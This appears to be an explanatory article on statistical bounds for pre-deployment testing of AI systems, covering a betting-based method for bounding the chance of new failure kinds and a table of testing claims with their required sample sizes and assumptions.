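A tester who recalculates a bound after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will stop too early more often than the stated confidence allows. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it.

Their method works like a series of bets that the chance of a test revealing a new kind of failure is below some limit u. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money. After each test, they multiply it by 1 + λ(u − Z), where Z is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the chance is u or more, the money can't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. A tester who reaches 20 can stop and conclude that the chance is below u.

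With u = 5% and λ = 1, each test without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 such tests in a row are enough, only three more than the 59 needed by a tester who fixes the number in advance. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times so that an early run of new failures doesn't ruin the tester permanently.

A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using a cheaper judge and checking only some of its verdicts cut the number of fully checked sessions to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

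These figures depend on what counts as a new kind of failure. A developer who calls every failure "unhelpful behaviour" will see nothing new after the first one. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing repairs would not have prevented it, which the developer can test. The sessions must also come from the same mix as future use, or from one that differs in a known way. The method does not weight failures by severity, so a 1% chance of a new kind of failure could mean a badly named file or a deleted database.

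### Claims and the tests they need

This table applies the arguments to the UK institute's twelve factors. Every claim also assumes that the judge is right. If people find a failure among the passed cases, this assumption is false. The claims with percentages hold with 95% confidence.

| Claim wanted | Tests needed, with no failures unless stated | Main assumptions | Observation that would refute them |
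|---|---|---|---|
| No pair of levels causes a failure | 64 | No factor or level is missing, and each row gives the same result every time | A row passes in one run and fails in another |
| No triple of levels causes a failure | 512 | The same | The same |
| No pair of levels causes failures in 5% of runs or more, whatever the other levels | 3,776 (64 rows, 59 runs each) | No factor or level is missing, and runs are independent | A failure depends on a condition outside the twelve factors |
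| Fewer than 0.12% of uses fail | 2,500 random uses | Tests match future use, and nobody seeks out failures | Records of later use show a different mix of situations, or an attack succeeds |
| A fitted model is wrong about fewer than 1% of configurations | At least 776 configurations to fit all pairs, with failures allowed, and 300 random ones to check the predictions, each run repeatedly | Behaviour depends mainly on single factors and pairs | A held-out configuration fails far more often than the model predicts |
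| The chance of a new kind of failure is known to within about 10 percentage points | 2,500 random uses, with failures allowed | Tests match future use, and the definition of a new kind stays fixed | New kinds appear after release more often than the estimate allows |
| No configuration fails | 7,372,800 | No factor or level is missing, and neither chance nor wording affects the result | A configuration passes in one wording and fails in another |
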